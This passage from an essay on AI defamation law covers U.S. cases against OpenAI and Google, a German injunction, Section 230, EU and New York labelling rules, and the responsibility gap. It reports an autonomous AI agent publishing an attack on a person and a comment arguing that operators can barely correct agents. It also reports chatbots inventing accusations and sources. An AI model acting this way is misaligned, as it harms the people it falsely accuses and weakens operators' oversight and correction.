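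Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Judge Tracie Cason gave three reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover. Each was enough to defeat his claim, so the case is a poor guide to how a plaintiff with better evidence would fare.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that its AI tools produced 22 false statements about him over about two months, including that he had sexually assaulted women, joined the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of them are true. On July 24, 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

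Delaware's standard for surviving a motion to dismiss is unusually low. The plaintiff's success only has to be possible, whereas federal courts require it to be plausible, which is somewhere between possible and probable. The judge wrote that she did not mean to express agreement with the allegations. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements but dropped the case, according to Claims Journal (2026).

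James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, contained the claim that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to continue in September 2026 and that Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14.

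### Publication

For defamation, a statement counts as published once one person other than the plaintiff reads it, but it has to be clear who communicated it. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's answer to Riehl was not a publication. According to Haynes Boone, the Georgia court refused to dismiss the case but didn't explain why. Cason later decided the case on other grounds, so whether a chatbot's answer counts as publication remains open.

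A chatbot's developer can argue that its product is just a tool, like a word processor, whose maker does not publish the lies people type with it. The comparison is fair if a user types a false accusation and asks the model to improve the grammar. It doesn't fit Riehl's case, because he asked about a lawsuit and OpenAI's program generated an accusation he had not supplied, which OpenAI's computers then sent to him.

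Joseph Meadows, a defamation lawyer quoted in The Daily Record (2025), thinks that who is legally responsible as the speaker may depend on how much people contributed to the text, and that developers, platforms and users could all face claims. The case is weakest against a developer whose model people download and run on their own computers, because that developer never sends anyone the generated text.

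In Starbuck's case, the parties disagreed about whether anyone else had received the statements. Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that Google argued Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce them and had not named "a single person who was actually misled". If only Starbuck saw the 22 answers, Google did not publish them in the legal sense.

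Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues received the statements, and that in 2025 two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He doesn't name the two people, and his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying them could become a problem. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name them yet.

Starbuck also relies on output from the AI allegedly stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not accuse its AI of constantly making things up and then ask the court to believe this number. Adams replied that she had to draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and that it was at least possible that the AI kept track of its users and that the number was correct.

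That may be the right answer under Delaware's rules, but the number is very weak evidence. A chatbot does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, so this figure could easily be another hallucination. Even if it is correct, it counts people who received something false about Starbuck, and they may not have seen any of the 22 statements in the lawsuit. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can ask for them in discovery.

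### Statement of fact

Under Georgia law, a statement can defame someone only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about them. Cason found that Riehl could not have understood ChatGPT's answer this way. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that ChatGPT had warned him that it could not access the internet. The model's training data also ended before the lawsuit began, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses".

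Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not". In a brief quoted by Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he argued that libel law would be very different if a few disclaimers were enough to avoid liability. The comparison suits general disclaimers, because a gossip who says this about every story gives listeners no way to tell which ones are false, and many will believe the next one anyway.

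Riehl's warnings were more specific than a general disclaimer. He knew that ChatGPT could not have read the document it was supposedly summarising, which gave him a strong reason to distrust that answer. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives users no reason to distrust one sentence more than another. Walters's defeat therefore doesn't show that a general disclaimer always protects a developer. Goldman points out that if one did, there would be no more lawsuits of this kind.

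Google has relied on disclaimers in both of the other cases, so far without success. Adams would not consider them because she did not know how they were worded, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She added that Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement. In Keene's case, Google pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described its Overviews as starting points for research. Durkin found that the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared. Both judges left the effect of the disclaimers to be decided later.

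In *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, Tedone (2026) expects Cason's reasoning to become harder to defend as people use AI for more of their work and trust it more. This reasoning is already a poor defence for a news site. Readers of Hoodline's false murder story saw a headline and a reporter's name above what looked like an ordinary crime report, and few would have taken it for unreliable AI output.

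### Negligence and actual malice

In the United States, a private individual suing for defamation usually has to prove at least negligence, which means the defendant failed to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove actual malice, and the Supreme Court later extended the rule to other public figures.

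Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It does not require spite. A defendant was reckless if they actually had serious doubts about the statement and published it anyway; carelessness is not enough. The plaintiff must prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one of "more likely than not".

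Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it had released ChatGPT knowing it would hallucinate. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had to show what precautions a reasonable company would have taken, but he offered no evidence of them. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not challenge this.

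A plaintiff with better evidence could make the narrower claim that ChatGPT should refuse to summarise documents it cannot read. It had told Riehl that it could not open a document and then summarised it. Refusing seems a reasonable precaution, and it would not have stopped OpenAI from offering ChatGPT. A separate problem, raised in the post on Eric Goldman's blog, is that the ruling in effect lets the leading company set the standard a court will hold it to. Smaller companies could then look negligent merely because they can't afford the same measures.

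In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence, under which a precaution is required if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *p*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a false accusation costs its victim $50,000. If the chance that a model will accuse a particular person in the next month is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 50 cents. No company could check everything its model might say about that person for 50 cents, so the test would not require it to.

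Now suppose the person complains and sends screenshots. The chance that the model will repeat the accusation might be one in two, making the expected loss $25,000. Blocking the answer might cost a few hundred dollars. These figures are invented, and Cason applied a test of professional skill rather than Hand's formula, but they illustrate why ignoring a complaint can be negligent even if releasing the model was not.

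### Can there be malice without a mind?

AI companies have a simple argument against any claim that requires actual malice:

1. Actual malice is a state of mind, namely knowing that a statement is false or having serious doubts about it.
2. A language model has no state of mind that the law recognises.
3. The people at the company did not know about the statement before the model produced it.
4. So nobody published the statement with actual malice.

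In *Can AI Defame?*, the law firm Crowell & Moring lists as one available defence the argument that hallucinations do not result from human choice and so cannot be malicious or reckless.

The argument is sound for a first hallucination that nobody could have predicted. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. The company's staff knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, but this is not the same as doubting a particular statement about Walters.

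The third premise may no longer be true after a complaint. American courts already look for malice in individual people when the defendant is a newspaper or a company. Adams explains that the plaintiff must "bring home" the state of mind to those responsible for the publication. If a Google employee knew what its AI was telling people about Starbuck, could have stopped it, and did not, no one has to decide whether the AI can think.

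Starbuck alleges that Google had several warnings. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him, and tagged the company's chief executive. An employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received further notices on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 statements in the lawsuit dates from August 14.

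Adams held that these allegations were enough for now. She had not seen the notices and did not know which statements, if any, they described, but they could have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for the AI, who could then have failed to act. Google argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling its engineers. Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for what the AI published, and left the matter for discovery.

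The case could depend on which falsehoods Starbuck's notices to Google identified. If he had complained only about the Capitol riot, Google had no reason to expect a story about a shooting. It did know that its AI was unreliable about him, but a court might consider that too general. His claim is probably strongest for accusations that the AI repeated after he had specifically complained about them. The riot is the most obvious candidate because it appears four times in his list.

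Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams found no authority requiring this in a complaint, but it may matter later in the case. A developer cannot delete one false claim from a model the way an editor deletes a sentence, but it can use ordinary software to block certain answers. In 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped writing when it reached certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false bribery claim. This solution is crude because it also blocks true statements about Hood and all statements about other people with his name.

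Starbuck's claim that Google defamed him deliberately is less convincing. He says Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery. A language model is not a reliable source on its developer's motives, and its answers tend to follow whatever the question presupposes. Internal messages or training instructions would be much better evidence of a plan to defame him.

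Starbuck also alleges that the AI invented sources, and Adams notes that courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of actual malice. That makes sense for a reporter, who can hardly invent a source without knowing it, but a source invented by a language model is not evidence of what anyone at Google knew.

Keene's case depends even more on what happened after he complained. The court has treated him as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice for statements related to the subject he is known for. He alleges that he complained to Google on May 27 and May 31, 2025, and again after June 27, and that the company privately apologised for an "unknown error". He also alleges that on June 15, 2026, an Overview still described him as serving a life sentence. If he can prove all this, Google would find it hard to argue that nobody there knew the claim was false.

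Some of the newer statements Keene complains about are weaker grounds for a lawsuit. One Overview allegedly called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and another mentioned a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies that he was a kingpin or ever sold guns, but Bot Mutiny doesn't report him denying that he sold drugs. A statement whose main point is true isn't defamatory merely because a detail is wrong, so Google could argue that these statements exaggerate something real, though it could not plausibly argue that about three murders. As of October 15, Google had not responded to the new complaint.

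### Damage

Walters admitted in his deposition that he had suffered no actual damages. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, according to the ABA Journal. Courts can sometimes presume that a false accusation caused harm, but Cason would not do so after Walters had admitted that it caused none. Only one person had read the accusation, and he soon learned it was false.

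Google argued that Starbuck had to allege specific damage because he lives in Tennessee, where courts do not presume it. Delaware does not require proof of financial loss for some kinds of accusation. Adams did not have to choose between the two states' laws, since Tennessee accepts emotional distress as damage and Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on his family. At trial he would still have to connect that fear to Google's answers. He is a political activist with a history of death threats, some of which may have had nothing to do with AI.

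Keene gives $2.5 million as the minimum in dispute on the first page of his new complaint but later asks for general damages of at least "$250.000.000", apparently meaning $250 million, and neither figure is evidence of what he lost.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may be better placed to prove damage. It alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive practices. It claims to have lost up to $200 million in sales, according to Law, disrupted's *Defamation and AI*. If former customers testify that they cancelled contracts after reading the Overview, their testimony would help show that the statement was published, that readers took it as fact, and that it caused damage. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, the company may need to prove only negligence.

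The company would still have to show that the Overview caused the cancellations, because customers also leave over prices or a neighbour's bad experience. No court had decided any of this by July 2025. Google had moved the case from state to federal court, and Haynes Boone report that a motion to send it back was then pending.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, she can sue him but not Facebook. A federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a service is protected even if it was told the post was false and did nothing.

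If Section 230 covered generated text, a complaint to the company that produced it would lose most of its legal effect. Google would not be liable even if the notices that Starbuck and Keene say they sent proved that it knew about the falsehoods. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case, so Adams had no reason to rule on it.

After the ruling, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argued in the Hoover Institution's recorded conversation *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The Federalist Society's *When AI Defames* also calls the idea that the law shields AI companies a common misunderstanding.

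The argument starts from the law's definition of a provider, which covers anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information. No website or user had made the accusation against Walters before it appeared in ChatGPT's output. OpenAI's program generated it, so OpenAI had no "somebody else" to blame.

The opposing argument is that a language model only recombines what people have written, much as a search engine does. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court considered a Google search result that placed a man's name next to the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case on the same page. The court held that Section 230 protected Google even though its software had selected and joined the two extracts. An AI Overview that confuses Keene with someone else contains a similar error.

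But in *O'Kroley* all the words came from an existing page, and Google added only the dots between them. An Overview can contain new sentences that appear on none of the pages it cites. Keene alleges that Google cited Wikipedia for the claim that he had received a life sentence, and that the Wikipedia article did not mention one. If he is right, no other provider was responsible for the claim. Section 230 might reasonably cover an Overview that copies a false sentence word for word from a website. Cases in between, such as a summary that drops the word "allegedly", will be difficult. Volokh and Bambauer's view is stronger for invented accusations.

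### When an outlet publishes the text

A newspaper that prints a chatbot's false accusation is easier to sue than the chatbot's developer, because the newspaper has clearly published the statement and its readers expect facts. After Walters lost, the American think tank AEI (2025) concluded that a plaintiff had slim odds against a developer but better odds against the newspaper. AEI considers this good policy because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors.

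Many American courts do not hold newspapers liable for reprinting a story from a reputable news agency if they had no reason to doubt it. A newspaper would struggle to claim the same protection for chatbot text that came with a warning to check it, because the warning that helps the developer also gives the newspaper a reason to doubt the text. Haynes Boone advises reporters to verify AI output as they would information from any other source.

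The Alabama verdict against The New York Times, which ESPN reported in August, was about ordinary reporting. If a language model had invented the player's presence at the shooting, the newspaper would still have had to answer for publishing the same false statement to the same readers. The main difference would have been the evidence about fault.

A public figure has a harder case because they must prove actual malice. According to The Daily Record, this may be difficult when a person relied on an AI's answer, unless there were clear warning signs. A reporter who believes a made-up quotation has been careless but has no serious doubts about it. One who prints an accusation after seeing that the chatbot's link leads nowhere had at least a reason to doubt it.

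If liability depends on whether a publisher had serious doubts about a story, an outlet can benefit from having nobody read its articles before publication. Suppose the owner of a site publishes 2,000 generated crime stories a month and knows that about ten of them accuse the wrong person. The owner can be 99.5% confident in any particular story, and so have no serious doubts about it, yet the site will falsely accuse about 120 people a year.

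In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that failing to investigate is not actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can be. A plaintiff could argue that an owner who knows about the ten stories and removes the editors is deliberately avoiding the truth. It is unclear whether a court would agree, because the newspaper in the 1989 case had avoided learning the truth about one particular accusation. The table roughly shows how a false accusation in a generated article might fare in an American court.

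| What the outlet's staff knew | If a private person sues | If a public figure sues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggested that the software made such errors | Uncertain, and depends on what checks a reasonable outlet would make | Very likely to fail |
| The software sometimes accused the wrong people | Good chance of success | Uncertain |
| Someone had already disproved this accusation before the outlet published it | Strong | Strong, if the person who published it knew |

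The order of events in the last row matters because American courts generally treat an online article as published once, on the day it appears, and judge the publisher's state of mind at that time. A complaint made the next day cannot prove that anyone knew the article was false when it went online, although a refusal to correct it may be some evidence of the publisher's attitude. A chatbot produces a new answer for each user, so a complaint can put its developer on notice before the next publication. Complaints may therefore help a plaintiff more against a chatbot's developer than against the publisher of a generated article.

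Section 230 does not protect an outlet's own articles, whoever or whatever wrote them. It also does not protect anyone who copies a chatbot's accusation into an article as their own work. It may protect a website that only hosts the article. For example, if an AI agent posts an attack on a blogging platform, the platform is probably safe from a lawsuit in the United States, but the operator's position is much less certain.

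*When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) reports on a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case that tests the law on AI-generated content. The coach may not be Kim Caldwell, the subject of the invented story about a $2 million gift. The legal questions in such a case depend on who is being sued. A claim against someone who posted generated text raises familiar questions about what that person knew, while a claim against the software's developer raises the unsettled questions from Walters and Starbuck.

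### Fanning's lawsuit and the liability of distributors

Dave Fanning, a Dublin DJ, sued BNN Breaking and Microsoft after BNN ran his photograph above a story about another man's trial and Microsoft's MSN portal promoted the story. The lawsuit was pending when The New York Times described it in 2024, and it is unclear whether or how it has since ended. The newspaper established that the photograph appeared with the story, but whether either company defamed him is for a court to decide.

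BNN would have struggled to defend itself. It chose to publish the story, and readers could tell from the photograph which broadcaster it was about. If Irish law applies, Fanning does not have to prove that BNN was careless or that he lost money. But collecting damages from a small site based in Hong Kong would be hard, which helps explain why a plaintiff would also sue Microsoft.

Irish law has a defence of "innocent publication" for defendants who were not the author, editor or publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe they were helping to defame someone. Microsoft did not write the story and could argue that it only passed on another company's article. Fanning could reply that putting a story on Irish users' homepage is an editorial choice, and that reasonable care includes finding out how a supplier produces its news. His argument would be much stronger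 if Microsoft had received complaints about BNN before his photograph appeared.

He would probably have lost against Microsoft in the United States. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal court held that Section 230 protected America Online from liability for a false story by Matt Drudge, a gossip columnist whom the company paid and promoted. MSN's relationship with BNN looks similar. But if Microsoft's own chatbot had written a false summary of the trial, the arguments against Section 230 protection would apply. American law may therefore protect a company that shows a supplier's false story to a whole country but not one whose chatbot tells the same story to a single user.

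### A German injunction against Google

A Munich court ruled against Google without having to find malice. When users searched for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with "scam", a word Google's autocomplete had suggested, an AI Overview said the company was known for dubious business practices and mentioned subscription traps and poor customer service. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, the court found that nobody had accused these publishers of misconduct and that the Overview had confused them with other companies.

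On May 28, 2026, the court issued a preliminary injunction ordering Google not to repeat the claims, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google had ignored a cease-and-desist letter from the publishers. Security Management's *Incorrect AI Liability* reports that the court also held that AI statements lack the free speech protection given to people's opinions, because an algorithm produces them.

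The publishers wanted the claims to stop, and a German court can prohibit a false statement even if the defendant was careful and honestly believed it. Damages, by contrast, would require proof of fault. Because of the First Amendment, an American judge would be very reluctant to ban a statement before trial, so a victim in the United States who only wants a correction may spend years arguing about a company's state of mind.

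The Munich decision is not a final judgment, as PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* points out, and Google has said that it will appeal. The decision also covers only particular claims about two companies. A model can express the same accusation in hundreds of ways, so it may produce a version that the order does not clearly cover, and the publishers would then have to go back to court.

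English law differs from both. As in *Hulton v Jones*, a newspaper's good intentions are no defence, so a program's lack of malice would usually be irrelevant. But since 2013 a plaintiff has had to show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Tedone thinks someone in Walters's position would struggle to show this, because the accusation had only one reader, who didn't believe it. No British court had ruled on a defamation claim over AI-generated content by November 2025, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). A person falsely accused on a widely read news site would find it much easier to prove serious harm, whether a reporter or a language model wrote the article.

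## Disclosure of AI use and responsibility for autonomous agents

To sue over a generated article, a plaintiff must be able to find a defendant. This depends on traceability, the ability to link a text to the person or organisation responsible for it. Most new rules on AI-written text deal instead with disclosure, which means telling readers that a language model wrote or helped to write a text.

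The Shambaugh affair shows that disclosure of AI use and responsibility for the text can occur separately. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent, but nobody has publicly confirmed who ran it, so no known person's reputation is at stake. Ars Technica's article about the attack didn't mention the AI tool behind its invented quotations, but the publication took responsibility for them. Shambaugh regards this response as a sign that accountability still works there, and he also points to the more than 1,300 comments under the publication's statement as evidence that readers knew whom to blame.

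| | A known person or company answers for the text | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Readers know about the AI | The AP's item on Apple's profits | MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh |
| Readers do not know | Ars Technica's article with the invented quotations | A content farm with invented reporters and a hidden owner |

Disclosing AI use mainly helps readers decide how far to trust an article. It does much less for a person the article accuses of a crime, because an "AI" label doesn't tell them whom to ask for a correction.

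### The European Union's rule on generated text

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty falls on the "deployer", the Act's term for whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, here usually the outlet.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these terms broadly. A text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people could read it. Matters of public interest include politics, policing, the courts, public health and any economic or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. A chatbot's answer to a single user doesn't count as published, so ChatGPT's false summary about the radio host Mark Walters would not have needed this label.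 The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Article means.

Readers must be able to see the label when they first see the text, without searching for it. Hoodline's tiny "AI" icon beside the byline would probably fail this test, as would NewsBreak's warning at the bottom of its story about a murder that never happened.

An outlet doesn't need a label if it meets two conditions. First, a person with relevant knowledge must have reviewed the substance of the text, or an editor with the power to change or reject it must have exercised real control. Checking the facts is the minimum, and a spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. The exemption lapses if a model makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, with a name and contact details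 that readers can easily find.

In effect, the exemption lets an outlet omit disclosure if a person checks the article before publication and its source can be traced. BNN Breaking could not have used it for stories that its staff checked only after publication. The Sacramento Bee probably could have, because the original reporters reviewed the AI version, even though they missed a mistake. An unlabelled article may still be wrong, but readers should be able to find out who is responsible for it.

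A voluntary code of practice, published on June 10, 2026, gives companies a standard way to show compliance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says that the code adds no new obligations and offers an optional EU icon for labels. About 190 organisations had signed by July 31, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The firm adds that outlets relying on the editorial exemption need documented procedures and cannot just assert that a review took place. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that news organisations can use the procedures they already have.

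Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A content farm with a turnover of €200,000 would therefore face a fine of at most €6,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense, and the authorities would first have to find the owner.

The rule has gaps that matter for hit pieces. It does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so a man who attacks his neighbour on a private blog may be exempt. A post about her divorce would probably fall outside the rule anyway, because it is not a matter of public interest. Companies that only host or distribute other people's text have no duty to label it, so Microsoft would not have had to label the BNN story that MSN promoted. The European Commission does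 encourage these companies to preserve existing labels.

### New York's FAIR News Act

New York may become the first American state to regulate how newsrooms use AI. Its legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed or vetoed it by October 1, according to *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. She has until December 31 to decide.

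The *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), a State Senate bill, would require a conspicuous notice at the top of any news content "substantially" created by generative AI and accessible in the state. Content eligible for copyright registration would not need a notice. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction and penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

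The copyright exemption depends on human authorship, whereas the European one depends on human review. American copyright does not protect an article generated entirely by a model, but it may protect one that a person has creatively rewritten. If an editor checks every fact in a generated crime report and changes nothing, the report needs a label in New York but not in Europe. If a reporter instead rewrites it in livelier prose without checking whether the district attorney is really the defendant, it might escape the label in New York but would still need one in Europe. The European test is better for readers, because they have more reason to care whether someone checked the accusation than whether someone improved the style.

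Earlier versions of New York's FAIR News Act required human oversight of AI systems, but the legislature removed that requirement. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) describes the final text as dealing only with labels. A site that published unchecked accusations could comply by adding a notice to each one.

Supporters of the bill include the NewsGuild, a journalists' union. Its president, Jon Schleuss, argues that newsrooms can currently ignore or change their own AI rules whenever they like. Opponents say the bill violates the First Amendment. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press distinguishes it from laws on advertising, because advertising has less constitutional protection than editorial content. He also fears that officials could use injunctions against outlets they dislike.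 That fear is reasonable, since an attorney general with subpoena powers could investigate how a newspaper produced a story about the attorney general.

Another objection is that the meaning of "substantially" is unclear. The R Street Institute predicts that cautious newsrooms will either label everything or stop using AI, and that small ones will suffer most because they cannot afford legal advice. The prediction seems exaggerated for tools that only transcribe interviews, since a court would be unlikely to treat transcription as writing an article. It is more convincing when a reporter uses a model to draft half a story and then edits it. If outlets labelled everything, the label would give readers no information.

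On November 20, Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that answers might be inaccurate. Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she considered it too broad, partly because it covered artistic content that nobody would take as fact. That objection applies less to the FAIR News Act, which covers news media, although its definition also includes entertainment programming. But regulating the press directly raises a more serious constitutional problem than regulating chatbots, so her veto is weak evidence of what she will do with the FAIR News Act.

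### Press regulators

British press regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. Steigenberger's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* explains that IPSO, which regulates many British newspapers and magazines, holds publishers to its Editors' Code whatever tools they use. The Code requires them to take care not to publish inaccurate information, so an editor cannot excuse an invented quotation by blaming a chatbot. In its guidance *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Impress, a smaller regulator, likewise tells publishers that their use of AI must be consistent with its Standards Code, and stresses human review.

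This approach avoids having to define how much AI use is substantial and focuses on whether the article is accurate. Its weakness is that publishers join these regulators voluntarily. Newspapers that join already have an editor and an address, while the owner of a content farm has no reason to join.

### What labels do to readers

Ideally, an AI label would make readers doubt false stories more without making them doubt true ones more. Suppose people rate the accuracy of true headlines at 60 out of 100 and false ones at 40. If a label lowers these ratings to 55 and 35, readers have become more sceptical but no better at telling true from false, because the gap is still 20 points.

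*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and made people less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants distrusted the labelled headlines because they assumed that AI had written them without any human supervision.

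In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Toff and Simon tested how American readers reacted to actual AI-generated news. Readers trusted an article less when it was labelled as AI-generated, even though they did not judge it less accurate or fair. Listing the sources used to produce the article largely removed this loss of trust. A newsroom that has done the reporting can usually supply such a list, but someone who invented a story would have to invent the sources too or cite real ones that readers could check.

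Labels may have less effect on arguments than on news. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, with no significant difference between messages labeled as written by an AI model, messages labeled as written by a human expert, and messages with no label. Readers can consider the reasons an argument gives, but they have little except the source to go on when judging a headline. A label might therefore have done more against DC Weekly's yacht story than against the Iranian operation's opinion columns.

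These results support the complaint that labels penalise honest outlets, since a newspaper loses some trust by admitting that it uses AI but none if it hides the fact. Hiding it is the normal practice, as the audit of American newspapers found disclosure in only seven of 200 flagged articles. Labelling only some AI text can also mislead readers about the rest. Experiments on fact-checking warnings have found an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false headlines make people more inclined to believe false headlines without them. AI labels might similarly lead readers to assume that people wrote the articles on an unlabelled content farm.

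The penalty is partly deserved when a label means that nobody checked the text. Under the European rule, a newspaper that reviews its generated articles and takes responsibility for them does not have to label them. If every publisher complied, labels would mostly mark text that no person had properly reviewed, which is close to what Altay and Gilardi's participants already assumed. The complaint remains valid for outlets that disclose more than the law requires, and for as long as dishonest publishers expect to get away with omitting the label.

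### The responsibility gap

Disclosure rules cannot settle who should answer for an article that an agent published on its own. One argument concludes that nobody should:

1. No person chose the words of the article or decided to publish it.
2. Only someone who made one of those choices can be responsible for the article.
3. The agent made them, but an agent cannot be held responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible.

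The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for a more careful version of this argument. We normally hold people responsible only for what they can control and, to some extent, predict. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways its maker and operator could not have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame them, but we cannot hold the machine responsible either.

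The first premise is uncertain in Shambaugh's case because it depends on an anonymous operator's account. The third is true in law, since nobody can sue an agent. Blaming an agent would also probably achieve little, because the operator can delete it and start an identical one a minute later.

The second premise is usually unstated, and it is false as a general rule. An employer may have to pay for a driver's accident even though nobody at the company decided to cause it. In *Hulton v Jones*, the newspaper was liable for defaming a man it had never heard of. An owner who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park can predict that it may bite someone, even without knowing whom.

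An operator can be responsible for an agent's attack on someone without having been able to predict that particular attack. MJ Rathbun could edit its own personality file, so its operator may not have been able to predict that it would attack Shambaugh over a charting library. But it was predictable that an unsupervised agent with a blog and orders to stand its ground might eventually publish something unfair about somebody. People who release an agent because it can act without them have chosen to accept some unpredictability, and they can limit what it is able to do.

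MJ Rathbun, or someone else using the agent's account, argued in a comment that an operator can do little to correct an agent except add a note to its instructions, whereas human employees can be retrained or dismissed. Shambaugh thought the comment confused and advised against relying on it. It is also wrong, because operators can switch the agent off, take away its password to the blog, or require approval for every post.

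In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the American law professors Ayres and Balkin give a legal reply to the argument. They accept that AI programs have no human-like intentions, but argue that this should not free the people and companies who design and deploy the programs from liability. The law can ascribe an intention to a program, or hold the people behind it to an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

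This reply works well for a private person suing in the United States, because negligence is already an objective standard. It works less well for a public figure, who must prove actual malice under a constitutional rule that a law professor's proposal cannot change. It also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the operator, the developer of the language model and whoever wrote the agent software.

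*The bot that bit back* (2026), an essay from the Berlin research institute HIIG on the Shambaugh case, distinguishes responsibility for a particular harmful statement (content responsibility) from responsibility for creating or operating a system that can produce such statements (system responsibility). The essay suggests that system responsibility may be the better choice when no person decided what the agent would say.

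The distinction is useful because each kind of responsibility requires different evidence. To establish content responsibility, Shambaugh would look for a message ordering the attack or approving a draft. System responsibility would depend on the agent's permissions, its personality file and whether anyone was reading its blog. But the definition of system responsibility needs a standard of reasonable care. Any language model can produce a harmful statement, so without that standard, everyone who ran one would be responsible for whatever it wrote.

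Even if the law holds someone liable for an agent's false accusation, there may be nobody to blame. Suppose an operator requires approval for every post and tests the agent for a month, but a previously unknown software fault lets one false accusation through. A legislature could still make the operator compensate the victim, reasoning that whoever benefits from a risky machine should pay for the harm it causes. It would be odd to call that operator a bad person, though, so the victim would have nobody to be angry with, even after receiving compensation and a correction.

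### Which statements about Shambaugh could be actionable

Shambaugh calls the agent's article defamatory, which is fair in the everyday sense of the word, but much of the article would probably not meet the American legal definition.

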